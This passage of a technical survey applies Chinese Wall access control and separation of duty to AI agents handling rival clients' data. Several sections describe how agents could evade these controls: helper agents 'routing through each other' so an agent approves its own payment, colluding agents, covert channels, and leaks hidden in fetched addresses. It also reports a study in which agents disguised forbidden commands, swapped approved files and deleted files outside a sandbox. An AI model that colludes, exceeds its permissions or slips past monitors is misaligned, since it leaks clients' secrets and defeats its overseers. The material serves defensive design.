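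The write rule restricts an agent more than the analysts Brewer and Nash had in mind. An analyst who has read two clients' files can no longer write to the system, but she can still think about what she has read and advise one of the clients in a meeting. Everything an agent produces leaves it as data, including replies, saved files, emails and tool requests, and the firm has to count all of these as writes if Theorem 4 is to protect its clients. An agent that has read two clients' files could then read more files but not produce any output.

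The write rule also increases the number of agents the firm needs. Three agents are enough to read all six clients' files, but an agent that reads a client's files and writes work into them can do so for that client alone. The firm therefore needs six agents if each client is to receive work based on its own files. Each agent can then read and write its own client's files indefinitely, and it can also read sanitised information. The firm loses only the work that combines two clients' confidential data. Some of that work is legitimate, such as advising on a loan from Bank A to Oil Company P when both have asked for the firm's advice. The 1989 model does not cover it, because every object belongs to exactly one company and no rule lets a client consent to share.

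### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply only to systems that meet several conditions, and recent proofs about agents rely on very similar ones. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each tool call an agent makes, and proves the monitor's core correct in Lean, a proof-checking language. The guarantees hold only if every relevant message and write passes through the monitor, the data is labelled correctly, the sanitising programs work as described, and calls happen one at a time.

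The system must check every access to every object, a principle called complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Agents make this difficult because they reach data through so many tools. Wei and Xiong report a 2026 survey of 7,973 live remote servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The survey found that 40.55% of them exposed tools without any authentication. A server that doesn't know who is calling cannot look up the caller's row in N, so the firm would have to send all its agents' calls through its own checkpoint. The checkpoint also has to recognise which calls are writes. Wei and Xiong warn that a single fetch can leak data. For example, the address an agent sends out to look up a web page can contain a client's figures.

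The proof of Theorem 1 also depends on requests arriving one at a time, since its second step assumes that one access came before the other. Suppose a new agent asks for Bank A's plan and Bank B's plan at the same moment, and the system checks both requests before it records either. Both checks find an empty row, so the agent receives both plans. The system must therefore check and record one request before it considers the next. Capozucca and colleagues similarly say that a write must be complete before the system lets the same subject read another client's files.

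Labels have to be correct, and in the 1989 model they never change. If someone files a Bank A email under Airline R, the rules will protect it as the airline's information and let an agent that works for Bank B read it. A document about two clients has no correct label, because the model allows only one company per object. Relabeling a document does not make it safe either, because the secret content is still there, as Shivakumar and colleagues note.

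Axiom 3 requires N to start empty. N records only what a subject has accessed through the system, so an empty row is misleading if the subject already knows a client's secrets. Sandhu says that a person who has seen company information elsewhere should start with a label that reflects it. An agent that starts with notes from earlier work needs the same treatment, as does a model trained on client documents.

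Finally, the theorems cover only information that moves through labelled objects. Sandhu observes that a consultant who wants to leak a secret can telephone a newspaper, and that no computer system can prevent this. In a tutorial on models of this kind, Sandhu also says they do not cover covert channels, which are routes that nobody designed for communication, such as the time a program takes to respond.

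*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) lists the channels that a record of an agent's actions can miss: the model's internal state, tools with hidden workings, summaries that lose track of their sources, people who copy data from one screen to another, and timing. The write rule covers summaries because it assumes that anything an agent writes may draw on everything it has read. It also makes a model's internal state harmless as long as only one agent uses that state. It doesn't cover timing, people who copy from screens, or a hidden tool that keeps data from one client's request and uses it in another's. It also doesn't cover the shared memory that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found in OpenClaw, unless the firm labels every stored note and checks each use of it as a read or a write.

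## Applying the rules to people, programs and sessions

Under the write rule, a subject that has read two clients' files can never write again. How much this matters depends on what counts as a subject. If the subject is an employee, she can't save anything more once she has read a second client's files. If it is a single run of a program, the firm can end that run and start another.

Brewer and Nash keep one access history for each employee. They define a user as a human being who causes a transaction in the system, and they warn against keeping a separate history for each pair of user and process (a running program). Suppose Jane, a consultant at the advisory firm, opens Bank A's plan in a spreadsheet and Bank B's plan in a word processor. If N has one row for "Jane, spreadsheet" and another for "Jane, word processor", each row contains only one bank, so the read rule grants both requests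 and Jane learns both banks' secrets.

Sandhu agrees that the read rule must apply to Jane herself, but he objects to applying the write rule to her. The write rule is meant to stop programs from copying data without their users' knowledge. It cannot stop Jane from repeating what she remembers, so the firm has to trust her not to do that anyway. Sandhu therefore limits what each program may write and lets Jane write for both Bank A and Oil Company P, as long as she uses a separate run of a program for each.

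### Users, principals and subjects

Sandhu splits Brewer and Nash's single idea of a subject into users, principals and subjects. A user is a human being. A principal is an identity under which the user logs in for a particular piece of work, an idea he takes from Saltzer and Schroeder. If Jane Doe works on projects Red and Blue, she can log in as JDoe.Red, JDoe.Blue or, for her personal files, JDoe. A subject is a running program with the rights of the one principal it runs for.

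Each person may have many principals but only one user identity. If Jane had two user identities, she could read Bank A's files under one and Bank B's under the other. Sandhu (1992) admits in *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy* that many systems break this requirement and that the firm has to enforce it by administrative means outside the computer. The requirement is harder to enforce for agents, because a developer can create a second agent account in a minute, whereas a second identity for Jane would need a false personnel record.

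### Labels that can name several clients

In the 1989 model, each file belongs to one client, but Sandhu's labels can name one client from each conflict class. For the advisory firm's three original classes, a label has one position each for the bank, the oil company and the airline. A dash (Sandhu writes ⊥) means the file contains nothing from any client in that class. Bank A's plan has the label [A, –, –], and a memo that combines it with Oil Company P's budget has the label [A, P, –]. Public information has the label [–, –, –].

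The first position has four values, the second has three and the third has two, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 labels. One is for public information, six name a single client, eleven name two clients and six name three. No label can name both Bank A and Bank B, because each label has only one position for a bank.

One label dominates another if it names the same client in every position where the other names one. For example, [A, P, –] dominates [A, –, –], and every label dominates [–, –, –]. Information may flow from a label only to labels that dominate it, so Bank A's figures may go into the joint memo, but nothing from the memo may go into Bank A's own files.

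When a program combines two files, the result needs a label that dominates both files' labels. The smallest such label is their least upper bound.

| Labels combined | Least upper bound |
|---|---|
| [A, –, –] and [A, P, –] | [A, P, –] |
| [A, –, –] and [–, P, –] | [A, P, –] |
| [A, –, –] and [B, –, –] | SYSHIGH |

SYSHIGH, short for "system high", is a 25th label that dominates all the others. Sandhu includes it because the labels must form a lattice, a mathematical structure in which every pair has a least upper bound, and none of the other 24 labels can cover two banks. The system never gives SYSHIGH to a user or a program, so nobody can read a file with that label.

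As Sharifi points out, the scheme assumes separate conflict classes. If Airline R is in dispute with Oil Company P, the label [–, P, R] should be forbidden, but it is one of the scheme's 24 labels. The firm can fix this by treating each label as a set of clients and removing every set that contains a conflicting pair. In this example, that removes the four labels that name both P and R, and combining files from the two companies then gives SYSHIGH. The remaining 20 labels and SYSHIGH still form a lattice.

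### How fixed session labels restore writing

Jane has a floating label, which grows as she reads more and never shrinks. When she logs in, she chooses a fixed label for the session, and her own label must dominate it.

| Event | Jane's label afterwards | Labels she may choose for a session |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the firm | [–, –, –] | [–, –, –] |
| Takes on Bank A | [A, –, –] | [–, –, –], [A, –, –] |
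| Takes on Oil Company P | [A, P, –] | [–, –, –], [A, –, –], [–, P, –], [A, P, –] |
| Asks for Bank B | refused, still [A, P, –] | the same four |

The system refuses Jane access to Bank B because adding it to her label would raise the label to SYSHIGH. This is the same read rule, with her label replacing her row in N as the record of what she has read.

In the morning, Jane opens a session labelled [A, –, –]. The programs she runs in it can read public information and Bank A's files, and they can save a valuation among Bank A's files. They cannot open Oil Company P's budget, although Jane herself is cleared for it. In the afternoon, she opens a session labelled [–, P, –] to write files for the oil company.

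The earlier leak between the oil companies needed a program that could read Oil Company P's budget and write to Bank A's files. None of Jane's sessions can do both. A session labelled [A, P, –] can read both clients' files, but it can write only to files whose label names both. The firm could use such a session when both clients have asked for advice on a loan from Bank A to Oil Company P, a case the 1989 model could not handle. The firm would still need each client's consent before it sent the joint memo to either of them.

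Sandhu's basic rule also lets a session write to a file it cannot read, so an [A, –, –] session could add to the joint memo. This leaks nothing, but Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, warns that a program could damage such a file by accident. The firm can avoid the risk by letting each session write only to files with exactly its own label.

In a footnote to the conference paper, Sandhu concedes that the original Bell-LaPadula model cannot express the Chinese Wall policy and that his version needs users' labels to float. His disagreement with Brewer and Nash is therefore smaller than it looks, because both approaches need a record of what each person has read. Sandhu keeps that record out of the rules for individual programs. Capozucca and colleagues note that he describes the floating only informally, and their machine-checked proofs cover Brewer and Nash's rules rather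 than his.

If an agent's session label is fixed, someone must decide which clients a task concerns before the task starts. Sandhu doesn't specify who raises a user's label, but mentions that it could be the user or the user's boss. An agent should not be able to raise its own label, since it might do so to get a minor detail. If an agent in an [A, –, –] session asks for an oil company's file, the system refuses, but the agent can still finish and save its valuation.

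### Allowing everything that is safe

Sandhu's scheme still refuses some harmless requests. It never lets a session that can read two clients' files write into either client's own files, even if no competitor will ever open them. Sharifi asked whether a system could achieve what he calls least-restrictive enforcement, refusing only the requests that would break the policy.

He represents the system's past as a graph with a point for each subject and each object. A read adds an arrow from the object to the subject, and a write adds an arrow from the subject to the object. Each arrow is labeled with the time of the access. Information can flow along a path of arrows only if no arrow has an earlier time than the one before it. For example, if an agent reads Oil Company P's budget at time 1 and writes a memo at time 2, information from the budget may have reached the memo, but not if the agent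 writes the memo first.

The policy can fail in two ways. A subject-violation occurs when information from two conflicting clients reaches the same subject, and an object-violation occurs when it reaches the same object. Either can occur without the other, but a file containing information from two conflicting clients will cause a subject-violation as soon as a new agent reads it.

Searching the whole graph at every request would be slow, and the graph would keep growing because it has to include deleted files and finished programs. Sharifi's algorithm gets the same answers from a set of client names attached to each subject and object:

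1. A new subject starts with an empty set, and a new file starts with the client it belongs to.
2. When a subject asks to read or write a file, the system combines the two sets. If the result contains two conflicting clients, the system refuses.
3. Otherwise, a read replaces the subject's set with the combined one, and a write replaces the file's set with it.

Files therefore have floating labels too. An agent that has read Bank A's plan and Oil Company P's budget may write to Bank A's files, but any file it changes will then be labeled with both companies' names.

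If a firm relied only on the check on reads to protect its clients, an agent working for Oil Company P could add a line to one of Oil Company Q's files. The file would then carry both companies' names, and the system would have to refuse everyone who asked to read it, including Q's own agent.

#### Why one agent's work must limit another's

Sharifi proves, using only two subjects, that this freedom has an unavoidable drawback. In the earlier case, Agent 1 reads Oil Company P's budget and writes to a file of Bank C. Agent 2, which has read Oil Company Q's budget, asks to read that file.

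Before this request, no agent or file has information from both oil companies, so a system that allows every safe state must have allowed everything up to that point. It must refuse this request, because granting it could give Agent 2 the secrets of both companies. But if Agent 1 had done nothing, the request would have been safe and the system would have had to grant it. Agent 2's access therefore depends on Agent 1's work. The argument uses no details of Sharifi's algorithm, so it applies to any system that allows every safe state and refuses unsafe ones.

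| | Brewer and Nash | Sandhu | Sharifi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose label or history grows | each user's | each user's | each subject's and each file's |
| Writing after reading two non-competing clients | never | yes, in a separate session for each | yes, unless rivals' data would meet |
| One agent's work can limit another's | no | no | yes |

This dependence would be an occasional nuisance with a few consultants, but with hundreds of agents running at once, it could make their work unpredictable. Suppose Agent 1 is about to write to the Bank C file just as Agent 2 wants to read it. The system grants both requests if Agent 2 goes first, but refuses Agent 2 if Agent 1 goes first. Whether Agent 2 can finish its task therefore depends on a few milliseconds, and a developer who runs the same task again may get a different result.

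Files that many agents share are the most exposed. For example, a glossary of financial terms may contain no client's information. If an agent that has read Bank A's and Oil Company P's files corrects one definition, the glossary takes on both names, and agents working for Bank B, Bank C or Oil Company Q can no longer open it.

Sandhu's scheme is the better choice for a firm that runs many agents. It refuses more requests, but its file and session labels stay fixed, so the permissions an agent has at the start of a task are still valid at the end. Least-restrictive enforcement makes more sense when a few agents must combine many clients' data and someone can resolve refusals.

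### How much history the system must keep

Storage is no reason to avoid rules that depend on history. With 1,000 sessions and 10,000 files, Brewer and Nash's matrix N has ten million entries, but Sharifi points out that a list of the clients each subject (here, a session) has read is enough. With six clients, that list takes six yes-or-no entries per session, or 6,000 in all. His own algorithm also needs six entries per file, for a total of 66,000, or about eight kilobytes.

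These lists do not record the order of the reads, and Fong (2004) proves in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* that the read rule does not need it. He studies monitors that remember only the set of accesses they have granted. An agent that has read both Bank A's files and Oil Company P's may now read the same files regardless of which it read first. Fong says the same method also works for Lin's version of the policy, in which conflicts need not fall into classes.

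Some policies do depend on the order of events. Fong's proof uses four events and a policy that allows only two sequences, *a b c d* and *b a d c*. After the first two events of either sequence, the monitor has recorded only the set {*a*, *b*}. It must allow *c* next to permit the first sequence and *d* next to permit the second, so it also accepts *a b d c*, which the policy forbids.

The same problem arises with information flow. If the record shows only that an agent read Oil Company P's budget and wrote a Bank A memo, and not which came first, nobody can tell whether the budget could have reached the memo. Brewer and Nash's write rule blocks any write to Bank A's files after the agent has read the budget, so if the record contains both accesses, the write came first. Sharifi's algorithm allows both orders, so it has to update the labels at each access to distinguish them. A log that timestamps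 each access would also preserve the order.

#### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A wider limit applies to every system that checks an agent's requests while it works. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that some identifiable bad event never happens. It must be possible to judge each run on its own, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later may repair it. The read rule meets these conditions because a run breaks it the moment an agent receives a second bank's file.

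The rule "Bank A's plan must not influence the advice to Bank B" does not meet these conditions. Suppose an agent that has read the plan puts the regional lender at the top of Bank B's list. Whether the plan influenced the ranking depends on what the agent would have recommended if the plan had been different, and the monitor records only the actual run. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this type can enforce exactly the absence of information flow, only a stricter policy that guarantees it.

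The write rule is a policy of that type. Schneider gives a simpler example, which forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. Both rules also block harmless work, because the monitor cannot distinguish harmless messages from harmful ones. His analysis also implies that when several monitors run together, the system enforces all their policies. The firm can therefore build its read rule, its write rule and its other checks as separate programs.

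Schneider's result does not cover methods that analyse a program's possible runs in advance or change the program before it starts. Those methods would be hard to apply to a language model because nobody can list all its possible responses.

### Letting the history follow what persists

Sandhu's scheme is safe because programs, unlike people, remember nothing between sessions. When Jane closes a word processor in her Bank A session and opens it again in her oil session, nothing from Bank A remains in it. The firm can treat an agent that starts every session empty the same way as the word processor. An agent that loads notes from earlier sessions remembers as Jane does, but the firm cannot trust the agent as it trusts her. Such an agent needs both a history that outlasts the session, like Jane's, and the write rule that applies to any program.

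The history should therefore stay with the stored information and pass to whatever loads it. Each saved note takes the label of the session that wrote it. A new session's label must dominate the labels of everything the session loads at startup. If only SYSHIGH dominates them all, the session must not start. Keeping the history under the agent's name instead would give wrong answers in several ordinary situations.

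| What happens | History kept by name | History kept by stored state |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent loads an old agent's notes | starts empty, which is unsafe | starts with the notes' labels |
| A developer copies an agent together with its memory | the copy starts empty, which is unsafe | both have the same labels |
| An agent restarts with nothing from its past | keeps old restrictions it no longer needs | starts empty |
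| Two agents use one memory | two separate histories, which is unsafe | each takes on the labels of what it loads |

Sharifi's algorithm needs this correction too. It deletes a subject's set when the subject ends, on the assumption that the subject will never come back. An agent that restarts with its old memory breaks that assumption, because its set is empty but it still holds clients' secrets.

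Some agent systems already share memory. In *LatticeMind* (2026), several agents write their findings to one persistent memory, a program settles any contradictions, and the next agent receives a single view of what is currently trusted. The design is meant to keep facts consistent and does not address confidentiality. If the advisory firm used such a system and one agent saved a finding from Bank A's plan, the next agent, working for Bank B, would receive that finding without having opened a Bank A file. The combined view needs a label that covers every finding that went into it, including any that the program rejected, because a rejected finding may have affected how the program settled a contradiction.

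The firm may clear a history only when it has erased the information that the history describes. Fong shows how to include this in the rules. He also proves that monitors that erase chosen events from their record can enforce some policies that a monitor with a permanent record cannot. For an agent, the erasing event would be a verified restart from an empty state. Jane has no equivalent, although Sandhu's tutorial suggests that a restriction on a consultant need last only long enough to avoid a conflict of interest.

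The firm needs to record what people have seen as well as what its agents have stored. If it tracked only sessions, Jane could start one empty session for Bank A and another for Bank B and read the answers from both, which is the loophole Brewer and Nash warned about. Sandhu's scheme closes it, because Jane's own label must dominate the label of every session she opens, and no label she can have covers two banks. If an agent runs on a schedule and sends its results to people who never opened a session, the system should check and raise each recipient's label as if they had read the client's files themselves.

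Agents can also start other agents. In Sandhu's tutorial, a program can start another only at its own label, and every program traces back to one user. So a helper that an agent starts in an [A, –, –] session has that label too. It needs the label even if it has opened no files, because its instructions may contain part of Bank A's plan.

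## Dynamic separation of duty and how its guarantee differs

Separation of duty stops one person from completing a sensitive task alone, whereas the Chinese Wall rules stop one subject from collecting the secrets of two competitors. Suppose the advisory firm owes a data supplier £40,000. One employee prepares the payment, and another checks it against the invoice and approves it. If one employee could do both, she could invent a supplier and pay herself. Splitting the work means she would need an accomplice, which greatly raises the risk of getting caught, as Simon and Zurko (1997) point out in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*.

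The policy therefore guarantees that a sensitive task involves a minimum number of people. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) defines the static form as a rule that nobody can have all the permissions for a sensitive task without the cooperation of a certain number of users. The dynamic form applies while work is under way, so an employee may prepare some payments and approve others, as long as she never does both for the same payment. Neither form keeps anything secret, since the preparer and the approver both read the invoice.

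### From fixed duties to a history on each payment

Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among their design principles in 1975. They credited Roger Needham with observing that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

In 1987, Clark and Wilson made separation of duty one of two main defences against fraud and error in commercial systems. They split each process into steps and required a different person for each. They also suggested choosing those people at random, so that colluders could work together only by chance. An administrator had to maintain the separation by hand when granting permissions. Simon and Zurko observe that this was difficult and administrators rarely repeated it, so in practice the permissions stayed fixed.

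Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, attached the rule to the object instead. Each object carries a list of the steps that people may perform on it, and the list turns into a history as they perform them. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, shows how this works for a voucher that leads to a cheque:

| Stage | Prepare | Approve | Issue |
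|---|---|---|---|
| New voucher | any clerk | any supervisor | any clerk |
| Tom has prepared it | Tom | any supervisor | any clerk |
| Dick has approved it | Tom | Dick | any clerk |
| Harry has issued the cheque | Tom | Dick | Harry |

The three names must differ. If Tom tries to issue the cheque after Dick approves the voucher, the system refuses, even though Tom is a clerk and may issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

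A voucher goes through a dozen steps at most, so its full history takes little space. A bank account may go through hundreds of debits and credits, and a firm with a few dozen clerks could not use a different clerk for each. Sandhu therefore lets people change an account only as a side effect of a step on a voucher, where the full check applies. For the account itself, the system records only one-off events, such as its opening, and who carried them out. That is enough to stop Dick from approving cheques on an account he opened.

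### Five versions of the rule

Simon and Zurko describe five versions of separation of duty in terms of roles. A role is a named job with a set of permissions, and users get those permissions by joining the role. Suppose payments at the advisory firm have three steps (prepare, approve and send), each with its own role. Jane wants to work on payment 17.

| Version | Rule | Effect on Jane |
|---|---|---|
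| Static | Nobody may belong to two conflicting roles | If she is a preparer, she can never approve any payment |
| Simple dynamic | A user may belong to both roles but not use them at the same time | She may prepare payment 17, leave that role and then approve it |
| Object-based | A user may use both roles at once but may not act on an object she has already acted on | She may prepare payment 17 and approve payment 18, but not approve 17 |
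| Operational | A user's roles together may not cover every step of the task | She may prepare and approve payment 17 if she can never send payments |
| History-based | A user's roles may cover every step, but she may not do every step on the same object | She may do any two steps on payment 17, but not all three |

The static version is the simplest, but it does not match how offices work. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a purchasing department where an idle officer helps to enter a backlog of invoices and a supervisor checks a complicated one. The department's real rule is that nobody checks an invoice she entered or authorises one she checked. The paper proposes the object-based version to express this rule.

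Object-based separation can also be too strict, because it stops Jane from taking a second, harmless step on the same payment. Operational separation stops her from doing all three steps, even on three different payments. Simon and Zurko combined the two into history-based separation to remove both restrictions. History-based separation can also specify an order. For example, it can let two managers approve a payment in either order, but only after someone has prepared it.

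Read literally, though, the history-based definition lets Jane both prepare and approve payment 17 if someone else sends it. If sending is automatic, the sender adds no check. The firm should therefore name the pairs of steps that need different people instead of only forbidding one person to do every step.

To enforce such rules, the system needs a record of who performed which action on which object. Simon and Zurko describe this record as a generalisation of the Chinese Wall matrix, which records only who accessed which object.

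### The standard's dynamic rule forgets

In 2004 the American National Standards Institute approved a role-based access control standard that began at NIST, the US standards agency. One of its components is named "Dynamic Separation of Duty". Li, Byun and Bertino explain in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control* that each constraint consists of a set of roles and a number *n*, and that no user may activate *n* or more of those roles in one session. With the set {preparer, approver} and *n* = 2, this is the simple dynamic version. Despite its name, the component does not record who prepared a payment.

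An agent that belongs to both roles gets these answers:

| Request | Session-based rule | Object-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1: prepare payment 17 | granted | granted |
| Session 1: also approve payment 18, which Jane prepared | refused | granted |
| Session 2, after session 1 has ended: approve payment 17 | granted | refused |

The session-based rule refuses the harmless request and grants the dangerous one. *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* (Chadwick, Xu and colleagues) interprets the standard slightly more broadly, as also covering roles that a user activates in several sessions at once. That interpretation would not change the last row, because the first session is over. The separation lasts only as long as the session, which for an agent may be a few minutes.

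Tidswell and Jaeger, in *An Access Control Model for Simplifying Constraint Expression*, distinguish the permissions a subject has been given, those it is using now and those it has ever used. Static separation checks the permissions given, and the standard's dynamic rule checks those in use now. Object-based and history-based rules check those ever used, as the Chinese Wall policy must also do.

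Chadwick and colleagues give the example of a bank teller who handles cash in the spring, is promoted to auditor in the summer and audits the spring's cash in the winter. Neither of the standard's rules prevents this, because she never holds both roles at once. The researchers propose tying each constraint to a piece of business, such as one audit period or one payment, and keeping the relevant history across sessions until that business ends.

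Deleting the history at that point is reasonable for a payment, because nobody can approve payment 17 again once it is complete, but it would be unsafe for an information barrier, where the history has to last as long as the agent has the information.

### When nobody is left to finish the task

Every rule that demands different people can leave a task with nobody allowed to finish it. Chadwick and colleagues use a tax refund with these steps:

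1. A clerk prepares a cheque.
2. Two different managers each approve or reject it.
3. A third manager collects their decisions and makes the final one.
4. A second clerk issues or voids the cheque.

The office needs three managers and two clerks. If it has only two managers, both can give their decisions, but nobody is then allowed to collect them, and the refund stops halfway. The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether all of a task's steps can be assigned to authorised parties without breaking a constraint.

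In general, this is as hard as the graph colouring that gives the minimum number of agents for a set of conflicting clients. If every employee may do every step but some pairs of steps need different people, the steps correspond to the clients and the employees to the agents. A proposed assignment is also easy to check, so the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

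The difficulty rarely matters for tasks of ordinary size. Five steps and 20 candidates give 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible assignments, which a computer can search in seconds. If every step needs a different person, as in Sandhu's vouchers, the problem is easy even for large tasks. The task can finish exactly when, for every group of steps, there are at least as many people authorised for one or more of those steps as there are steps in the group.

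A task can also get stuck when enough people exist but one of them takes the wrong step first. In Sandhu's example, a supervisor prepares a voucher because the clerks are busy or at lunch, as supervisors are allowed to do. No other supervisor is available to approve it, and when two clerks become free, they can't approve it either because clerks may not approve vouchers. Had the supervisor waited, one clerk could have prepared the voucher, the supervisor could have approved it, and the other clerk could have issued the cheque. A system can avoid this by checking, before it grants each step, that there will still be people to do the remaining steps.

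Sandhu suggests cancelling the voucher and starting again, having a clerk redo the first step, or keeping the data and replacing the supervisor's name with that of a clerk who accepts responsibility. Nash and Poland compare redoing the step to crossing out a signature so that someone else can sign. They warn that staff will break rules that do not allow for lunch breaks, for example by borrowing passwords.

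Changing the name works for a payment because responsibility can pass from one person to another, but it cannot repair a breach of an information barrier because the agent that read the file still has its contents.

### Why two agents may not be two parties

A firm can start another agent in seconds whenever it needs an approver, but the second agent adds protection only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two copies of one model have the same training and may make the same errors, so a forged invoice that deceives the preparer may also deceive the approver. How often this would happen is uncertain, and it probably varies with the task and with what each copy is shown.

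In 1990, Sandhu considered a similar question about payments that programs prepare, approve and issue without human decisions. Others had argued that a single program could do all three steps, as long as its programmer did not run it. Sandhu preferred three programs, with a rule that no single programmer may modify all of them. For agents, the equivalent is to have different people control the preparer's and the approver's instructions and tools. Using models from different developers may also help, although the models could still make the same mistake.

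Nash and Poland describe a commercial device that built in this kind of independence. The RGL250, a hand-held unit for authenticating payment instructions, divided a bank's authorising officers into a Green team and a Yellow team. Managers activated one or two officers from each team every day, and each instruction needed approval from both teams. Several thousand units were in use. A firm could similarly draw its approvers from a group that shares no members with its preparers.

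Agents can also defeat the rule by helping each other. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes a warning from the risk company Kovrr that a human cannot approve his own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose an agent prepares payment 17, starts a helper and tells it to approve the payment. The two names in the record satisfy the object-based rule, but the preparer made both decisions.

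Simon and Zurko group all of a person's login identities and apply the rule to the whole group. The firm can do the same with an agent and every helper it starts. This would not catch two separately created agents that agree to approve each other's payments. Clark and Wilson's random selection would make such an agreement harder to use, provided that the system chooses the approver and the preparer cannot write the approver's instructions.

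*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents at Amazon that builds in some of these limits. One model proposes a risky action, and another model, which has no tools, judges it. An agent can give its helpers only permissions it already has, and it can never give any to itself. Text that deceives an approver with no tools can at worst produce a wrong approval, because the approver cannot carry out the action itself.

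### What a study of privileged agents measured

Jing tested how much a division of roles protects a computer from an agent that can run commands and change files. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules and does not use a language model. It can allow an action, refuse it or ask a human, and it refuses if the human does not answer. Jing assumed that an attacker controls everything the agent produces but cannot change the gate, its rules or the log.

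Each approval covers only the exact bytes that the gate examined, and the executor checks them again before running anything. Jing added this after an early version approved one file and then ran another that an attacker had swapped in. Two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. With the executor's check, the system blocked 90.3% of changed or misused approvals, up from 61.3%. Each approval also works only once. With this limit, the system blocked all attempts to reuse an approval, up from 77.8%.

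The full test had 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks and 117 working attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, with exact-byte checks | 30.8% | 0% |
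| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on where the agent's programs can write. It accounts for the difference between the last two rows, so dividing the roles was not enough by itself. It also caused all the refusals of normal work, because it allowed writes in fewer places than the gate did.

The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran 66 attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of them (7.6%) had an effect. The model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed, so the close agreement between the two rates is less reassuring than it looks. In one of the five, the agent deleted a file outside its permitted area because the file was on a different disk volume.

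Instructions alone did much worse. Jing told three language models to seek approval before any dangerous action, and together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumed that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. When Jing repeated each case five times, each model gave the same answer every time in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

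One fault Jing found is particularly serious for rules that depend on history. When eight programs wrote to the log at once, it lost 31.32% of the records. If the record naming a payment's preparer is lost, an object-based rule will let the preparer approve the payment. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower.

Jing did not test agents that collude, and the attacks were mostly attempts to damage or take over the computer rather than to leak one client's secrets to another. The results support placing a fixed gate and a sandbox outside the model, but they provide little evidence about whether a second agent would make a good approver.

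### A separate approver for releases across the barrier

Separation of duty and the Chinese Wall rules cannot replace each other. Suppose one agent reads Bank A's acquisition plan and writes a list of targets, and another approves the list and sends it to Bank B. This satisfies separation of duty because two agents took part, but it leaks Bank A's secret. Conversely, an agent that has read only Bank A's files could both prepare and approve a fraudulent payment for Bank A without breaking the Chinese Wall rules.

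A history-based rule can work like the read rule if it treats "read Bank A's files" and "read Bank B's files" as incompatible steps. But it would not track Bank A's information into a memo that someone else reads later. Covering that case requires the write rule or labels that move with the information.

Separation of duty is most useful where the firm has to make exceptions to the barrier. These exceptions include sanitising information, releasing work that draws on two clients' files, clearing an agent's history and removing a pair from the list of conflicts. A person or program that could do any of these alone could breach the barrier.

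Suppose Bank A and Oil Company P have both agreed to receive a joint memo about a loan. An agent that may read both clients' files drafts it, and the release then takes three steps:

1. The agent submits the exact text and the names of the recipients.
2. An approver that the agent did not start and cannot instruct checks the text against what each client agreed to share.
3. A separate program sends that text once, to those recipients.

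Jing's exact-byte approvals fit the last step well. If the agent adds the oil company's cash balance after the check, the text no longer matches what was approved, and the program does not send it.

The read rule applies to the approver too, so the three banks would need three approvers if each remembers what it reads. An automated approver that starts each decision with no memory of earlier ones and returns only yes or no could serve all the clients. A human approver cannot forget, and Jing warns that humans can be persuaded to grant an agent wider access.

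Eisenach and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which no process that can read private data may also send it. Once a step of a plan has access to private source files, neither that step nor any later one has a network connection. An advisory firm could use the same rule to ensure that an agent with Bank A's files cannot contact anyone directly and that all its work must pass through the approver.

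A second check can also catch wrong labels before any agent reads a file. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store in which agents can read only versions that a human steward has reviewed and published. If the steward also confirmed which client each document concerns, one employee's filing mistake would be less likely to expose Bank A's email to an agent working for Bank B.

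The formal approaches compare as follows, with each guarantee depending on the assumptions beside it.

| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed access list | No subject opens a file outside its list | An administrator knows in advance who will need what | Either no free choice of client or no protection between the rivals on one list |
| Brewer and Nash | No subject receives two competitors' secrets, even through other subjects | The system checks every access, labels are correct and each history starts empty | A subject that has read two clients' files can no longer write |
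| Sandhu's lattice | The same separation between programs, with writing still possible | Someone sets each session's label correctly, and people do not repeat what they remember | Separate sessions for separate clients, and some harmless writes refused |
| Least-restrictive enforcement | Conflicting clients' information never meets, and the system refuses nothing else | The system updates labels correctly at every read and write | One agent's work can block another's without warning |
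| Session-based separation of duty | No subject uses conflicting roles in the same session | Using the roles one after the other does no harm | Some harmless combinations refused, and no memory after the session ends |
| History-based separation of duty | No subject does all the incompatible steps on one object | The log is complete, identities last and the parties are independent | More parties, tasks that can get stuck and no limit on where information flows |

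## Information barriers in banks and securities firms

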